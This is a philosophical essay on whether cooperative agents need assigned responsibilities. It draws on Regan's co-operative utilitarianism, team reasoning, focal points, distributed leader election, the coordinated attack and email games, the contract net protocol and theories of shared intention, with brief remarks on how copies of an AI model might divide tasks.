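In Regan's five-step procedure, an agent holds herself ready to co-operate, works out who else is willing and able to, and works out how everyone else is behaving. She then finds the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others are doing, and does her part in it. If Whiff and Poof both follow the procedure, they both push and get the best result, worth 10. If Poof is set on not pushing, Whiff finds he has nobody to co-operate with and doesn't push either. That yields 6, whereas pushing alone would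 have yielded nothing. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang, who says that when a lifeboat needs two people to launch it, a lone volunteer "can only stand and wait".

The second step makes the procedure safer than a simple rule of always doing one's part in the best plan for everybody. Dietz objects to the simple rule with an example in which two people ought to paint a house together, and one of them is supposed to mix the paints. If the other walks out and the job is too big for one person, mixing the paints is pointless.

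Regan also proved that if a theory requires only acts, such as pushing or not pushing, the people who satisfy it may still miss the best result open to them as a group. His own theory therefore covers how people decide as well as what they do. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a blog post about his book, explains that agents have to use his decision procedure, not just do what it would have recommended. Dietz objects that if Whiff and Poof are both unwilling to co-operate and neither pushes, Regan can fault their motives but not their acts. Dietz finds it obvious that they shouldn't have acted that way.

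Working out who is willing is hard because Whiff has to be right that Poof is willing, that Poof understands the buttons, that Poof has recognised Whiff as willing, and so on. If Poof gets nearly all of this right but wrongly decides at his last check that Whiff has made a mistake, he leaves his button alone while Whiff pushes, and the result is worth nothing. An extra check for that error could also go wrong.

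Regan's solution was a procedure that agents repeat in rounds. In each round, every agent drops from her list anyone who has made a mistake and finds the best plan for those who remain. Before acting, she considers whether the others on her list are also about to stop checking. If any of them is starting another round, she does too. Regan proved that agents who make no errors in this procedure end up with the same list and the same plan after a finite number of rounds.

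But the loop contains a small coordination problem. Once only reliable co-operators are left, they can all stop or all go round again, and either works as long as they all do the same. Regan acknowledged that his procedure doesn't specify which they should do, and compared this to act utilitarianism, which Whiff and Poof can satisfy in two ways. In practice the gap is harmless because stopping at the first opportunity is the obvious choice, and the simplified procedure he suggested for everyday use assumes that everyone will make it. The agents then succeed partly because one option is obvious, which has nothing to do with their willingness to co-operate.

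The procedure also assumes that agents have correct beliefs about each other, but doesn't explain how they form those beliefs. Regan thought that people in large groups could manage by estimating how many others were willing to take part. Someone deciding whether to join the rising against the dictator needs to know only whether at least 500 people are willing, not which of her neighbours are.

### Asking what "we" should do

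The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold reached much the same advice in a different way. Game theorists call a game like Whiff and Poof's "Hi-Lo" because it has a high prize and a low one. The players get a prize only if they make the same choice. Nearly everyone finds it obvious that both should push. Yet standard game theory, like act utilitarianism, allows both to hold back, because it requires only that each player respond in the best way to what she expects the other to do.

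In team reasoning, a player who thinks of herself as a member of a group asks "What should we do?" She compares the combinations of acts open to the group, picks the best, and does her part in it. Whiff compares outcomes worth 10, 6 and nothing, sees that both players should push, and pushes. He doesn't have to predict what Poof will do, so he avoids the regress of predictions about predictions.

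People already choose the movements of their own limbs together. Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, describes a driver stuck behind a slow truck who will lose her job if she is late. She will arrive on time if she both accelerates and changes lanes, crash if she does only one, and be late if she does neither. It would be absurd for her to decide what to do with her foot by predicting what her hands will do, since both will do what she intends.

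Whiff has no such control over Poof's hand. Portmore holds that an agent should count on someone's co-operation only if she can ensure it, for instance by having the right attitudes herself. A team reasoner could be less strict and ask how likely the other is to reason in the same way. If Poof pushes with probability *p*, Whiff can expect 10*p* from pushing and 6(1 − *p*) from not pushing, so pushing is better whenever *p* is above 3/8, even if Whiff doubts that Poof will push.

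Philosophers disagree about whether people need to ask "What should we do?" Stephanie Collins, replying to critics of her 2019 book *Group Duties*, defends "coalition-reasoning", in which each person presumes that the others will do their part in the best pattern, because they all believe it is best and believe the others think so too. One critic objected that a shared goal is no evidence that the others will aim for the high prize rather than the low one. Collins answered that her presumption is no more of a brute psychological fact than the switch to thinking as "we". Both players should push on either account, so the dispute hardly matters here.

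Hi-Lo is the best case for doing without assignment. Nobody has assigned Whiff or Poof a role and they can't talk, but they still get the best result because one combination is better than all the others. But when Ruth and Sam ask what they should do about the two swimmers, the answer is that one should go left and the other right, which doesn't settle which way Ruth should run. The rising can present a similar problem. If 600 people are willing, only 500 are needed, and everyone who joins runs some risk, the best plan is for exactly 500 to rise, and the 600 then have to settle which 100 will stay at home.

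Regan saw this difficulty and sketched an addition to his procedure. Each agent tentatively picks one of the best plans and checks whether the others have picked the same one. If they haven't, everyone picks again. Ruth and Sam, picking at random between two plans, would need two rounds on average. For ten agents dividing ten tasks, the chance that all ten pick the same plan in a given round is about one in 10^59. Regan called this way of handling ties "not even remotely practical in most cases".

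### Picking the obvious one

People do much better than this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling told 42 people that they and an unseen partner would win a prize if both named the same side of a coin. Heads and tails are equally good answers, but 36 of the 42 said heads. Two people drawn at random from a large group that split the same way would match about three times in four. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an answer that stands out so that each person expects the other to expect it.

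Ruth and Sam need a focal point that sends them in different directions. If Ruth is standing further to the left, the rule "each take the nearer swimmer" will work. So will a rule based on their names, such as alphabetical order from left to right. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected in 1989 that a rational agent has no reason to choose an option merely because it stands out, since she should choose it only if she expects the others to. Team reasoning offers an answer, because the rules for choosing between the two equally good combinations can differ in value. If both rescuers follow the nearer-swimmer rule, they save both swimmers, which is better than they can expect from tossing separate coins. The choice of rule is then a Hi-Lo game, in which "What should we do?" has a single best answer. Bacharach developed this idea by treating how players describe their options as part of the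 game.

If Ruth is standing on the right, she would go right under the nearer-swimmer rule and left under the alphabetical rule. Most people would probably think of distance first, because it is visible and relevant to rescue, while alphabetical order is neither. But the tie returns if two good rules conflict, as nearness and strength could on Goodin's beach.

Knowing more may not help. People find focal points partly because they notice so little. An agent that noticed everything would see thousands of differences between Ruth and Sam, from their heights to the number of letters in their surnames, and could base a rule on any of them. It might favour the simplest rule, but which rule is simplest can depend on the language the agent uses to state it. Better-informed agents may therefore have more ways to break a tie but find it harder to settle on the same one.

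A precedent can settle the matter. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* observes that the more closely a situation resembles one people have solved before, the more reason each has to expect the same solution. It then argues that ideal act utilitarians could never establish a precedent, for the reasons Hodgson gave about trust. This seems too strong, because a precedent can begin by accident. If Ruth happened to go left and Sam right last summer, both know it, and neither can think of anything else that favours one combination, they have a reason to do the same this year. That reason doesn't depend on either having trusted the other before.

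### Identical machines

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of the problem, in which nothing distinguishes one agent from another. In *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980), Dana Angluin asked how much information processors in a network need about their own identities to perform useful tasks together. One such task is electing a leader, so that exactly one processor identifies itself as the leader. She showed that in some symmetric networks, identical processors that use no randomness cannot be guaranteed to elect one.

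Better reasoning would not help five identical processors in a ring choose a leader. Each has a left and a right neighbour, none has a number, and all run the same program from the same starting state. If they work in step, they all send the same messages in the first step, so they all receive the same messages and move to the same new state. They are therefore still identical at the start of the second step, and of every later one. If one ever declares itself leader, the other four do so at the same moment. A cleverer program or more messages wouldn't change this, because all five would still run the same program and send the same messages.

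The argument depends on the symmetry of the ring. In a star-shaped network, the middle processor is connected to all the others, so a program can make the processor with the most connections the leader. If the five processors in the ring have distinct numbers, they can pass the numbers around until each has seen all five, and the one with the highest number leads.

Random draws also work. Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh showed in 1981 that processors in a ring can elect a leader with probability one if they know how many of them there are. In a simple version, each draws a random number and passes it round, the highest wins, and any that tie for highest draw again. If ten processors draw from a million numbers, the chance that any two draw the same one is about 1 in 22,000. Randomness helps much less when agents must act without seeing each other's draws, as when a hundred bathers each decide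 at random whether to swim out.

Angluin's result doesn't apply directly to most copies of an AI model. Developers usually run language models with some randomness in the choice of each word, so copies with the same prompt soon diverge. But each copy draws its randomness independently, and some options are more likely than others. If each of ten copies has a 70% chance of choosing the most obvious task, about seven will choose it.

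A distinct label for each copy would help more. Suppose that Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents had each received a number from 1 to 45, with the 15 projects numbered as well. Agent 1 could take project 1, agent 2 project 2, and so on, starting again at project 1 with agent 16, so that every project got exactly three agents. The agents would still have to choose the same rule. But copies of one model tend to find the same things obvious, which makes them bad at choosing different tasks and may make them good at choosing the same rule for dividing the tasks. This may be the strongest argument that capable agents can do without a manager. If their shared habits of thought lead them to the same rule, they need only a small difference between them that they all know about.

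### Can a crowd have a duty?

Team reasoners ask what "we" should do, and Goodin likewise assumes that rescue is everyone's responsibility before anyone is assigned to it. Some philosophers doubt that an unorganised crowd can have duties.

Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, discusses five strangers who witness a car crash. Two of them keep other cars away, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. No one person could have saved the driver, so if people have only the duties they can carry out, no individual had a duty to save him. The group itself couldn't have had the duty either, because Schwenkenbecher thinks that only agents can have duties, and the five were not an organisation. She argues instead that the five held a single duty jointly, as two people perform one dance. She doesn't extend this to all of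 humanity, because people scattered across the world have too little chance of acting jointly.

Her view lies between two others. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of bystanders could be morally responsible, as a group, for failing to subdue an attacker. Larry May stressed that loose groups can organise themselves and then act, which suggests their members' first duty is to organise.

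Collins holds that a group has duties only if its members have a procedure for making decisions together. Each member must be committed to the procedure, contribute to it and be able to act for the group through it. Members of other groups have only individual duties to co-ordinate with one another so that help arrives. One critic had argued that a crowd on a beach can have a duty because each person in it can deliberate from the group's point of view. Collins replied that her dog wouldn't have duties just because she could deliberate from its point of view about what it ought to do.

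Both sides leave open who does what. Five people who jointly owe the driver a rescue do not fulfil that duty if all five phone for an ambulance, and in Schwenkenbecher's example they have to communicate before they can help. Collins considers an emergency in which only two of three people are needed. She says that if it isn't yet clear who should stay out of the way, each has a duty to act until enough people are acting, and then the rest should stay back. This is good advice at a roadside, where people step forward one at a time and the others can see them, but on Goodin's crowded beach it would cause the crush, because hundreds of people could be in the water before anyone knew that enough were already helping.

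Whether the bathers hold one duty together or hundreds of individual duties to coordinate, they need some way to send one person in and keep the others out, so the argument from coordination doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved.

### Is a shared rule already an assignment?

Suppose everyone on the beach knows and accepts the rule that the nearest person goes. When a swimmer gets into trouble, the nearest bather has a reason to go in and everyone else has a reason to stay out, just as if the town had posted a lifeguard. So the rule in effect assigns the rescue, even though nobody has appointed anyone.

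*Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* supports this reading. It treats institutions as equilibria in complex games, meaning patterns that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do, and holds that people have specific responsibilities within them. The rule "the nearest goes" is a very small institution by that definition.

If every successful way of co-ordinating counts as assignment, the claim that agents who must co-ordinate need assignment is trivially true. A useful test for assignment is whether the others have a reason to keep out because of who the chosen agent is, before they see her move. Whiff and Poof fail this test, because both push and neither has to keep out. Bathers who toss coins privately also fail, because nobody knows who is going in. A lottery with a public result passes, as do the lifeguard's appointment and the rule that the nearest person goes.

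On this test, better reasoning can remove the need for assignment when one combination is uniquely best and doesn't depend on telling the agents apart. When several are equally good, the agents still end up with assigned responsibilities, but they can often work them out from a known rule and a set of labels, without a town council to assign them.

Without the council, a bad arrangement is harder to fix. A town can replace a poor lifeguard, but nobody is in charge of changing the rule "the nearest goes" if the nearest person is often a poor swimmer. A bather who starts following a better rule by herself may go into the water along with the nearest person, so the bathers would all have to change rules together. They would then have to coordinate again, this time on which rule to adopt and when.

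## Does communication make assignment unnecessary?

Agents who can talk may seem not to need responsibilities assigned in advance, because they can settle who does what when the need arises. Bathers who want to change their rule could meet and vote. Ruth only has to shout "I'll take the left one" before she and Sam start running. Some results in computer science support this view, if the messages are good enough.

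### The best case for talking

In a decentralised decision problem, several agents share one aim, but each sees only part of the situation and must act on what it has seen. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time if they stop to exchange messages. A solution gives each robot a policy that covers what it will do after every series of observations it might make. The problem is to decide whether any set of policies would reach a given average score in a fixed number of steps.

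Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents this problem is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Solving it exactly probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a single agent who also sees only part of the situation, exponential time is enough.

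The proof uses a game that shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Two players each see one square of an enormous grid and name a type of tile to put there. They lose if they have the same square and name different tiles, or if they have adjoining squares and name tiles that don't fit together. Neither knows the other's square, so to be sure never to lose, both must have the same pattern in mind for the whole grid. If they could talk, they would only have to tell each other their squares and find two tiles that fit.

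In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002; online copy dated 2011), Pynadath and Tambe proved that under strict conditions, communication makes a team's problem no harder than that of a single agent who receives all the observations and controls every agent's actions. The conditions are that messages are free, instant and accurate, and that each agent can report everything it observes. Pynadath and Tambe also showed that such a team can't do better by keeping quiet or lying, because an agent who has heard everything can always act as it would have acted if it had heard less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty of the decentralised problem to the agents having no shared picture of the situation. A channel that makes every observation public would give them one.

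Each condition is hard to meet. Messages are free only if sending them takes nothing away from the work, but a swimmer who shouts loses breath. They are instant only if they arrive before anyone has to act. Their accuracy must be common knowledge, so that no sender wonders whether the others have understood. A complete report would include things that are hard to put into words, such as a rescuer's feeling that the current is about to turn.

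### What perfect messages leave open

Pynadath and Tambe also found that when every agent can see the whole situation, communication makes no difference to how well the team can do. This seems to conflict with the beach example, where Ruth's shout would help even though she and Sam can both see the whole beach.

The result concerns the best set of policies and assumes that the agents will all follow the same set. Two sets of policies save both swimmers. A planner who instructs Ruth and Sam can choose either, and Bernstein and colleagues say they have this kind of central planning in mind. If Ruth and Sam each work out a best set for themselves, Ruth may follow her half of one set while Sam follows his half of the other.

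Ruth and Sam already share all the relevant observations, so they need to communicate only a decision. Once Sam has heard Ruth's shout, he has a reason to leave the left-hand swimmer to her before he sees her move. The shout is therefore an assignment by the same test as the lifeguard's appointment, although neither Ruth nor Sam had a role a moment earlier.

If both agents shout "I'll take the left one" at the same moment, they still need something else, such as their names or a random draw, to break the tie.

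### When a message may not arrive

A shout may also go unheard. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use the coordinated attack problem to analyse unreliable messages. Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

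Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. A now knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know that A knows this, so B can't be sure that A will attack. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A can't be sure that B received it. However many times the messenger gets through, the general who sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived.

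To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some number is, and take the smallest. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if it hasn't, since otherwise the first might attack alone. But then the last message is unnecessary and a smaller number would be enough, which contradicts our having taken the smallest. The smallest number can't be zero, because B would never have heard of the plan.

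Halpern and Moses showed that the generals can guarantee a joint attack only if it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. Each message that arrives adds at most one more layer of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires every layer. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, they proved more generally that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them.

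*A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the coordinated attack problem assumes the generals have no initial plans for attack. If they had agreed in person to attack at dawn, they wouldn't need the messenger. This is a strong argument for assigning some responsibilities before the agents separate, because people can get common knowledge of an arrangement by making it face to face, even if they could never get it over an unreliable channel.

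Telling each agent separately is not a good substitute for telling them all together. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Each sees the other's mud, so each knows that at least one child is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because if her own forehead is clean, Bob sees no mud. Their father announces to everyone that at least one child is muddy, and asks whether anyone can prove that they are. Both say no. Alice then realises that Bob would have said yes if her forehead had been clean, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons in the same way. If their father had instead told each child in secret, neither could have worked this out.

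People can also get common knowledge by belonging to a community. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means. A lifeguard's chair probably works this way too. Regular bathers know whose job the rescue is and know that the others know.

Most divisions of work don't require as much certainty as the generals do. Launching a two-person lifeboat may, if a volunteer who starts alone will be swept away. Ruth and Sam's problem is easier. Suppose Sam hears nine shouts out of ten. Ruth shouts and goes left without waiting for a reply. If Sam hears her, they save both swimmers, and if he doesn't, he tosses a coin. They save 1.95 swimmers on average, compared with 1.5 if she says nothing. She needs no acknowledgement because going left is at least as good as going right whether or not he has heard. The generals could also act without an acknowledgement if they accepted a small risk.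 If one messenger in ten fails to get through, and A sends three by separate routes, B will miss the message only about once in a thousand.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that being nearly certain may not be enough for people to coordinate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Rubinstein's Proof*, Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. There is a 51% chance that circumstances favour A and a 49% chance that they favour B, and only Lizzi learns which. If they favour B, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, which confirms, and the computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message goes missing. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. Suppose that when circumstances favour B, each player gets 2 if both choose B, a player who chooses B alone loses 4, and a player who chooses A gets 0.

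If one message in a hundred goes missing and Joanna has received none, circumstances almost certainly favour A, so she chooses A. Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and had no reply. There was a 1% chance that the message would go missing, and a 0.99% chance that it would arrive but the reply would go missing, so it is slightly more likely than not that Joanna has received nothing and will choose A. Lizzi would lose about 1 on average by choosing B, so she chooses A as well. If Joanna has received only one message, she can reason about Lizzi in the same way, and the same reasoning applies however many messages they have received. The computers will exchange about a hundred on average. Both players may therefore know that B would be better, and know that the other knows it, and still choose A.

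*Faulty Communication* extends this result to more realistic timing and to more than two players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that the players can coordinate if a mediator informs both of them, as long as messages fail rarely enough. Someone with a loudhailer could be the mediator on a beach.

Rubinstein's result also depends on who bears the loss. In his game, a player who chooses B alone bears all of it, but agents with a single aim would both count it as a loss. Suppose that both lose 4 whenever only one of them chooses B, and that Joanna chooses B if she has received any message. If Lizzi has sent one message and had no reply, she loses about 2 on average by choosing A and about 1 by choosing B, so she should choose B. Agents with one aim can therefore rely on a single message that usually arrives, provided that each expects the other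 to rely on it too. So the email game is less of a problem for Goodin's bathers than for people who are looking after themselves.

### The cost of talking

Even when messages are reliable, a large group can need many channels to communicate. If every pair of agents has its own channel, *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, because each agent has *n* − 1 partners and each channel is shared by two agents. Connecting every agent to one coordinator outside the group takes only *n* channels. Ten agents would need 45 channels without a coordinator and 10 with one, while a hundred agents would need 4,950 without and 100 with.

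A shared message board, like the forum that Anthropic gave its bug-hunting agents, makes most of these channels unnecessary, but the agents still have to read the messages. If a hundred agents each post once and read everyone else's posts, they do 9,900 readings in total. A coordinator can instead collect a hundred reports and send back a hundred instructions, but those instructions are assignments. A coordinator who merely passed on all the reports would reduce the number of channels but not the amount of reading. Either kind of coordinator can become a bottleneck, and if it breaks down, the agents lose contact with one another.

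Agents can send fewer messages by deciding when one is worth sending. Tambe's STEAM program, which is based on a theory of joint intention, does this. When an agent in STEAM sees that the team has reached its goal, it tells the others only if the expected loss from their not knowing is greater than the burden of sending the message. Suppose a searcher finds a missing child, and there is a 30% chance that the others don't know and will waste ten hours looking. A radio call is then worth making if it takes less than three hours' work. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send more messages than it should in a significant range of settings. But their exact rule requires an agent to consider every possible sequence of situations and observations. With ten possible situations, ten possible combinations of observations and five steps, there are ten billion sequences.

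When sending messages can reduce the agents' reward, finding the best policies is NEXP-complete again unless every agent can see the whole situation or none can see any of it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they considered, though sharing information could improve the agents' performance. Agents that communicate also have to plan what to say and when, as well as what to do.

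Talking also takes time. A drowning person may go under within a minute. If a rescuer needs 40 seconds to reach him, the people on the beach have at most 20 seconds to decide who should go. A hundred people who each spent two seconds saying how near they were and how well they could swim would need more than three minutes. Somebody could point to the woman in the red cap in two seconds, but this is quick because it assigns her the rescue without discussion. With a lifeguard on duty, the bathers don't need even those two seconds. The delay matters little to two neighbours deciding who will clear a shared gutter, because they can take a week to decide.

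### Announcement, bids and award

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers to divide up work by negotiation, with no permanent coordinator. A computer with a task to give out becomes the manager of that task, and the computer that takes it on becomes the contractor. Any computer can play either role, and can manage one task while serving as contractor for another.

Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of the computers have sensors, and others are better at processing data. A computer that needs data acts as a manager and announces the task, the qualifications for bidding (having a sensor and being in the right area), the information a bid should contain and the deadline. Each qualified computer bids for the task announced by the manager that seems nearest, giving its position and a list of its sensors. The manager awards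 contracts to a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. In the sample messages, computer 42 offers three sensors and computer 25 awards it a contract to use two of them. A contractor can also split its task and invite bids for the parts. If a contractor breaks down, the manager can notice and announce the task again.

Smith had to balance the number of messages against delay. Bids are binding, and a computer can have several outstanding at once, so it may win several contracts and have to queue them, which can spread the work less evenly. Letting winners refuse would take at least one more message per contract, and allowing each computer only one bid at a time would leave it idle while it waited for an answer. A manager that already knows which computer is right for a task can skip the announcement and bidding and send an award directly, though the recipient may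 refuse it. Even a system built for negotiation can therefore save messages by assigning some tasks directly.

The award is also an assignment. One computer now has the task, and the others leave it alone even before the contractor has done anything. The losing bidders don't hear who won, but they keep out because under the protocol a computer works on such a task only after receiving an award. The contract net is therefore a form of dynamic assignment, which means giving out and changing tasks while the work is under way. It has no fixed list of who does what, but the computers still have assigned responsibilities.

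The computers also need a way to determine who should make the announcement. This is easy in Smith's traffic network because each manager already has an "area of responsibility" and announces its own task. On Goodin's beach, hundreds of people see the same swimmer at once. If they all acted as managers, they could announce the rescue hundreds of times and award it to dozens of different people. Negotiation works much better if one agent is already in charge of assigning the task.

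### Before the talking or before the acting?

Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, studied teams in which every agent sees the whole situation. Like Ruth and Sam, such agents may find several equally good plans and need to settle on the same one. He considered three ways they could do this: following a convention, communicating, and learning from repeated attempts.

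These three routes help to separate the claim that agents must have their assignments before they talk from the claim that they must have them before they act. A group that follows a convention has its assignments, or a rule that produces them, before anybody speaks, while a group that communicates can start without any and create them by talking.

Agents who can talk therefore don't need assignments in advance when messages are good enough and there is time to send them. Ruth's shout and Smith's awards both create assignments that didn't exist before. The agents do need some things in advance, such as a common language and a way to decide who speaks first, but these can be the same for every task and needn't specify who will do it. When time is short, the connection is poor or a mistake would be very serious, agents may have to rely on assignments they settled earlier.

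The claim about acting is harder to reject. Agents who must all commit at once can't be sure of dividing the work well until it has been settled who does what, and talking is one way to settle it.

Learning is an exception, because the agents begin to act before they have any assignments. Suppose Ruth and Sam patrol a beach together every day. Each morning they toss separate coins to decide which half to patrol, and once they choose different halves, they keep them. This takes two days on average, and the chance that they are still patrolling the same half after five days is 1 in 32. Each then has their own half, without anyone assigning it or the two of them discussing it. This is an easy way to divide a patrol if the first few mornings are quiet, but it doesn't help if two swimmers are drowning on the first day.

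## Are shared plans an alternative to assignment or a form of it?

Ruth and Sam could avoid the wasted mornings by agreeing to patrol together and working out the details as they went. Many philosophers and computer scientists think that acting together always involves something like this shared plan, which can be unfinished when the participants start. If they are right, willing helpers might need only a shared plan, without anyone assigning responsibilities. Whether this is a real alternative to assignment depends on what in the plan determines who does what.

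Suppose a third rescuer, Mina, has joined Ruth and Sam, and two swimmers are in trouble again. Ruth swims to the one on the left, Sam swims to the one on the right, and Mina stays on the sand to keep everyone in view and help people ashore. Halfway to his swimmer, Sam tires and can't go on.

### Intending to act together

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. Each of the three rescuers intends that they save the swimmers together, and that they do it partly through the others' intentions. Bratman calls these intentions interlocking. They exclude what he calls the "mafia sense" of going to San Francisco together, in which one traveller gets the other there by shutting him in the boot of the car. Each rescuer also intends that their subplans mesh, which means that the rescuers can carry out all of the subplans together. If the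 beach has only one float and Ruth and Sam each plan to take it, their subplans don't mesh.

These subplans settle who does what, and people can share an intention before they have any. Bratman requires only that they intend their subplans to mesh. If the subplans don't mesh yet, the intention guides the bargaining that makes them fit. So the three can run down to the water with a fully shared intention to save both swimmers and still not know which way Ruth should go. She and Sam already want their actions to fit together, but that doesn't settle which way she should go.

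Margaret Gilbert rejects Bratman's method of starting from personal intentions. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), she holds that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". In one of her examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. Gilbert uses the case to show that people can share an intention without having made an agreement. It also shows that they can share one before settling the details, since Jake and Kirsten already intend to go when neither has yet taken on the job of buying the tickets.

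A joint commitment also makes each party answerable to the others for doing his part, and no party can cancel it alone. As Bratman (2008) describes Gilbert's view, participants are entitled to hold each other accountable for playing their roles, and this entitlement is not essentially moral. If Sam turned back because he was bored, a stranger on the beach might criticize him too, but Ruth and Mina could rebuke him as his partners.

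But they can rebuke him for abandoning the right-hand swimmer only if that swimmer was his responsibility. Before anyone had taken on that part, they could have blamed him only for refusing to help or for walking off while they were deciding. Bratman thinks such obligations usually accompany shared intentions but aren't part of what a shared intention is. Whichever of them is right, accountability for a particular swimmer depends on a division of labour that the shared intention doesn't supply by itself.

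### A duty to tell the others

Drivers in a convoy act together, while drivers in ordinary traffic only coordinate. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares a convoy to a single agent with its own beliefs, goals and intentions. The earlier *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains what keeps a convoy together by examining how one might break up.

In their convoy example, A drives ahead to lead B home until B recognises the way. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to keep leading and can speed off, leaving B puzzled. The convoy can also break up without either driver changing his mind, for example if B has to pull over with car trouble and A drives on, concluding that B now knows the way.

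Levesque and colleagues propose the joint persistent goal as a remedy. Two agents have one if they mutually believe that the goal has not been achieved and that they both want to achieve it. They must also keep believing that each has it as at least a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that it has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that their reason for it no longer holds. An agent has a weak goal if he is still pursuing the goal, or if he has privately concluded that it has been achieved or is impossible and wants to let the other know.

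The weak goal fixes a problem with the obvious definition of a joint goal, which requires both agents to keep wanting the goal until they mutually believe it is achieved or hopeless. An agent who discovers alone that the goal is hopeless can't keep pursuing it, so he would no longer meet the definition. With the weak goal, he stops trying but still has to tell his partner. Partners who can count on being told have less reason to quit when they are merely suspicious.

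In this account, the joint action typically includes a part for each agent, such as Ruth's going left and Sam's going right, but Levesque and colleagues don't explain how the agents chose those parts. They add that agents are not committed to their own parts in isolation. Someone who has agreed to help lift a piano has no reason to keep lifting one end after the other person has let go.

What happens when Sam tires therefore depends on how the rescuers describe their goal. If their goal is that Ruth saves the left-hand swimmer and Sam the right-hand one, it is now hopeless. Sam must say so, and once everyone knows, the commitment is over even though a swimmer is still drowning. If their goal is that both swimmers live, it is still achievable, because Mina is fresh. But then the definition doesn't strictly require Sam to report that he is tired, because his tiredness doesn't make the goal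 hopeless. He still wants both swimmers to live, which is reason enough to wave. The rescuers need a lasting goal and a division of labour that they can change without giving up the goal.

Levesque and colleagues also assume that partners can always reach the mutual belief they need, which Halpern and Moses's generals could not do by messenger. Friedenberg and Halpern (*Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, 2023) argue that requiring common belief is too strong, since what we would naturally call joint behaviour can occur without it. They propose a variant, "action-stamped" common belief, which concerns what agents believe when they act rather than what they all believe at one moment. This suits a beach, where Ruth may have her face in the water when Mina sets off to replace Sam.

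### Parts that nobody holds yet

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes shared plans that can be incomplete at first. Its model, SharedPlans, is a specification for designing computer agents that work together. The main example is a dinner for which Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together.

Kate *intends to* make the appetiser, so she has to work out how and eventually do it. The lasagne is Dan's job, so she can't intend to make it, but she *intends that* he be able to. This commits her to keeping out of his way and considering whether she can help. If there is only one lasagne dish, she won't use it for the appetiser. If she intended only that they make dinner, she could take the dish and reason that Dan might make spaghetti instead. But she can only take account of the needs she knows about, so if she doesn't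 know that his recipe needs mushrooms, she may use them all.

Goodin's lifeguard needed the bathers to stay out of the water, but an agent who intends that someone else succeed also gives active help. Grosz and Kraus include a rule that agents consider helping a partner when this reduces the total resources they themselves spend on the joint task. For example, Dan is already chopping onions for his sauce, so he chops an extra one for Kate. Mina intends that Sam reach his swimmer, so if she saw Sam struggling, she would throw him the float before he tired.

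A group has a full SharedPlan when it has settled on a complete method and somebody is committed to each basic step. Groups seldom have one before they start work. They usually have a partial SharedPlan, in which some part may still lack a method or someone to do it. Grosz and Kraus call a part that nobody has taken on "unreconciled". The members mutually believe that one of them could do it, and each is considering whether to commit to its being done. Once they firmly intend that somebody do it, each member has to consider what would help, such as volunteering or persuading someone else.

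This explains why willing partners don't forget the right-hand swimmer, but it doesn't determine who should attempt the rescue, so all three might consider going. Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that designers must weigh the time needed to find a suitable agent against the work wasted when several agents consider the same act, and they leave the choice of procedure open. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance describe the general problem in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*. A team may have a plan that would work and still be unable to achieve its goal, because several incompatible plans would work and the members can't choose parts that belong to the same plan.

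A full SharedPlan that gives different people different parts is therefore a set of assigned responsibilities. Even before Ruth sees Sam move, she has a reason to leave the right-hand swimmer to him, because that part is his. The exception is a plan in which everyone does the same thing, as when Whiff and Poof both push. A partial plan may only commit people to assigning some of the parts later.

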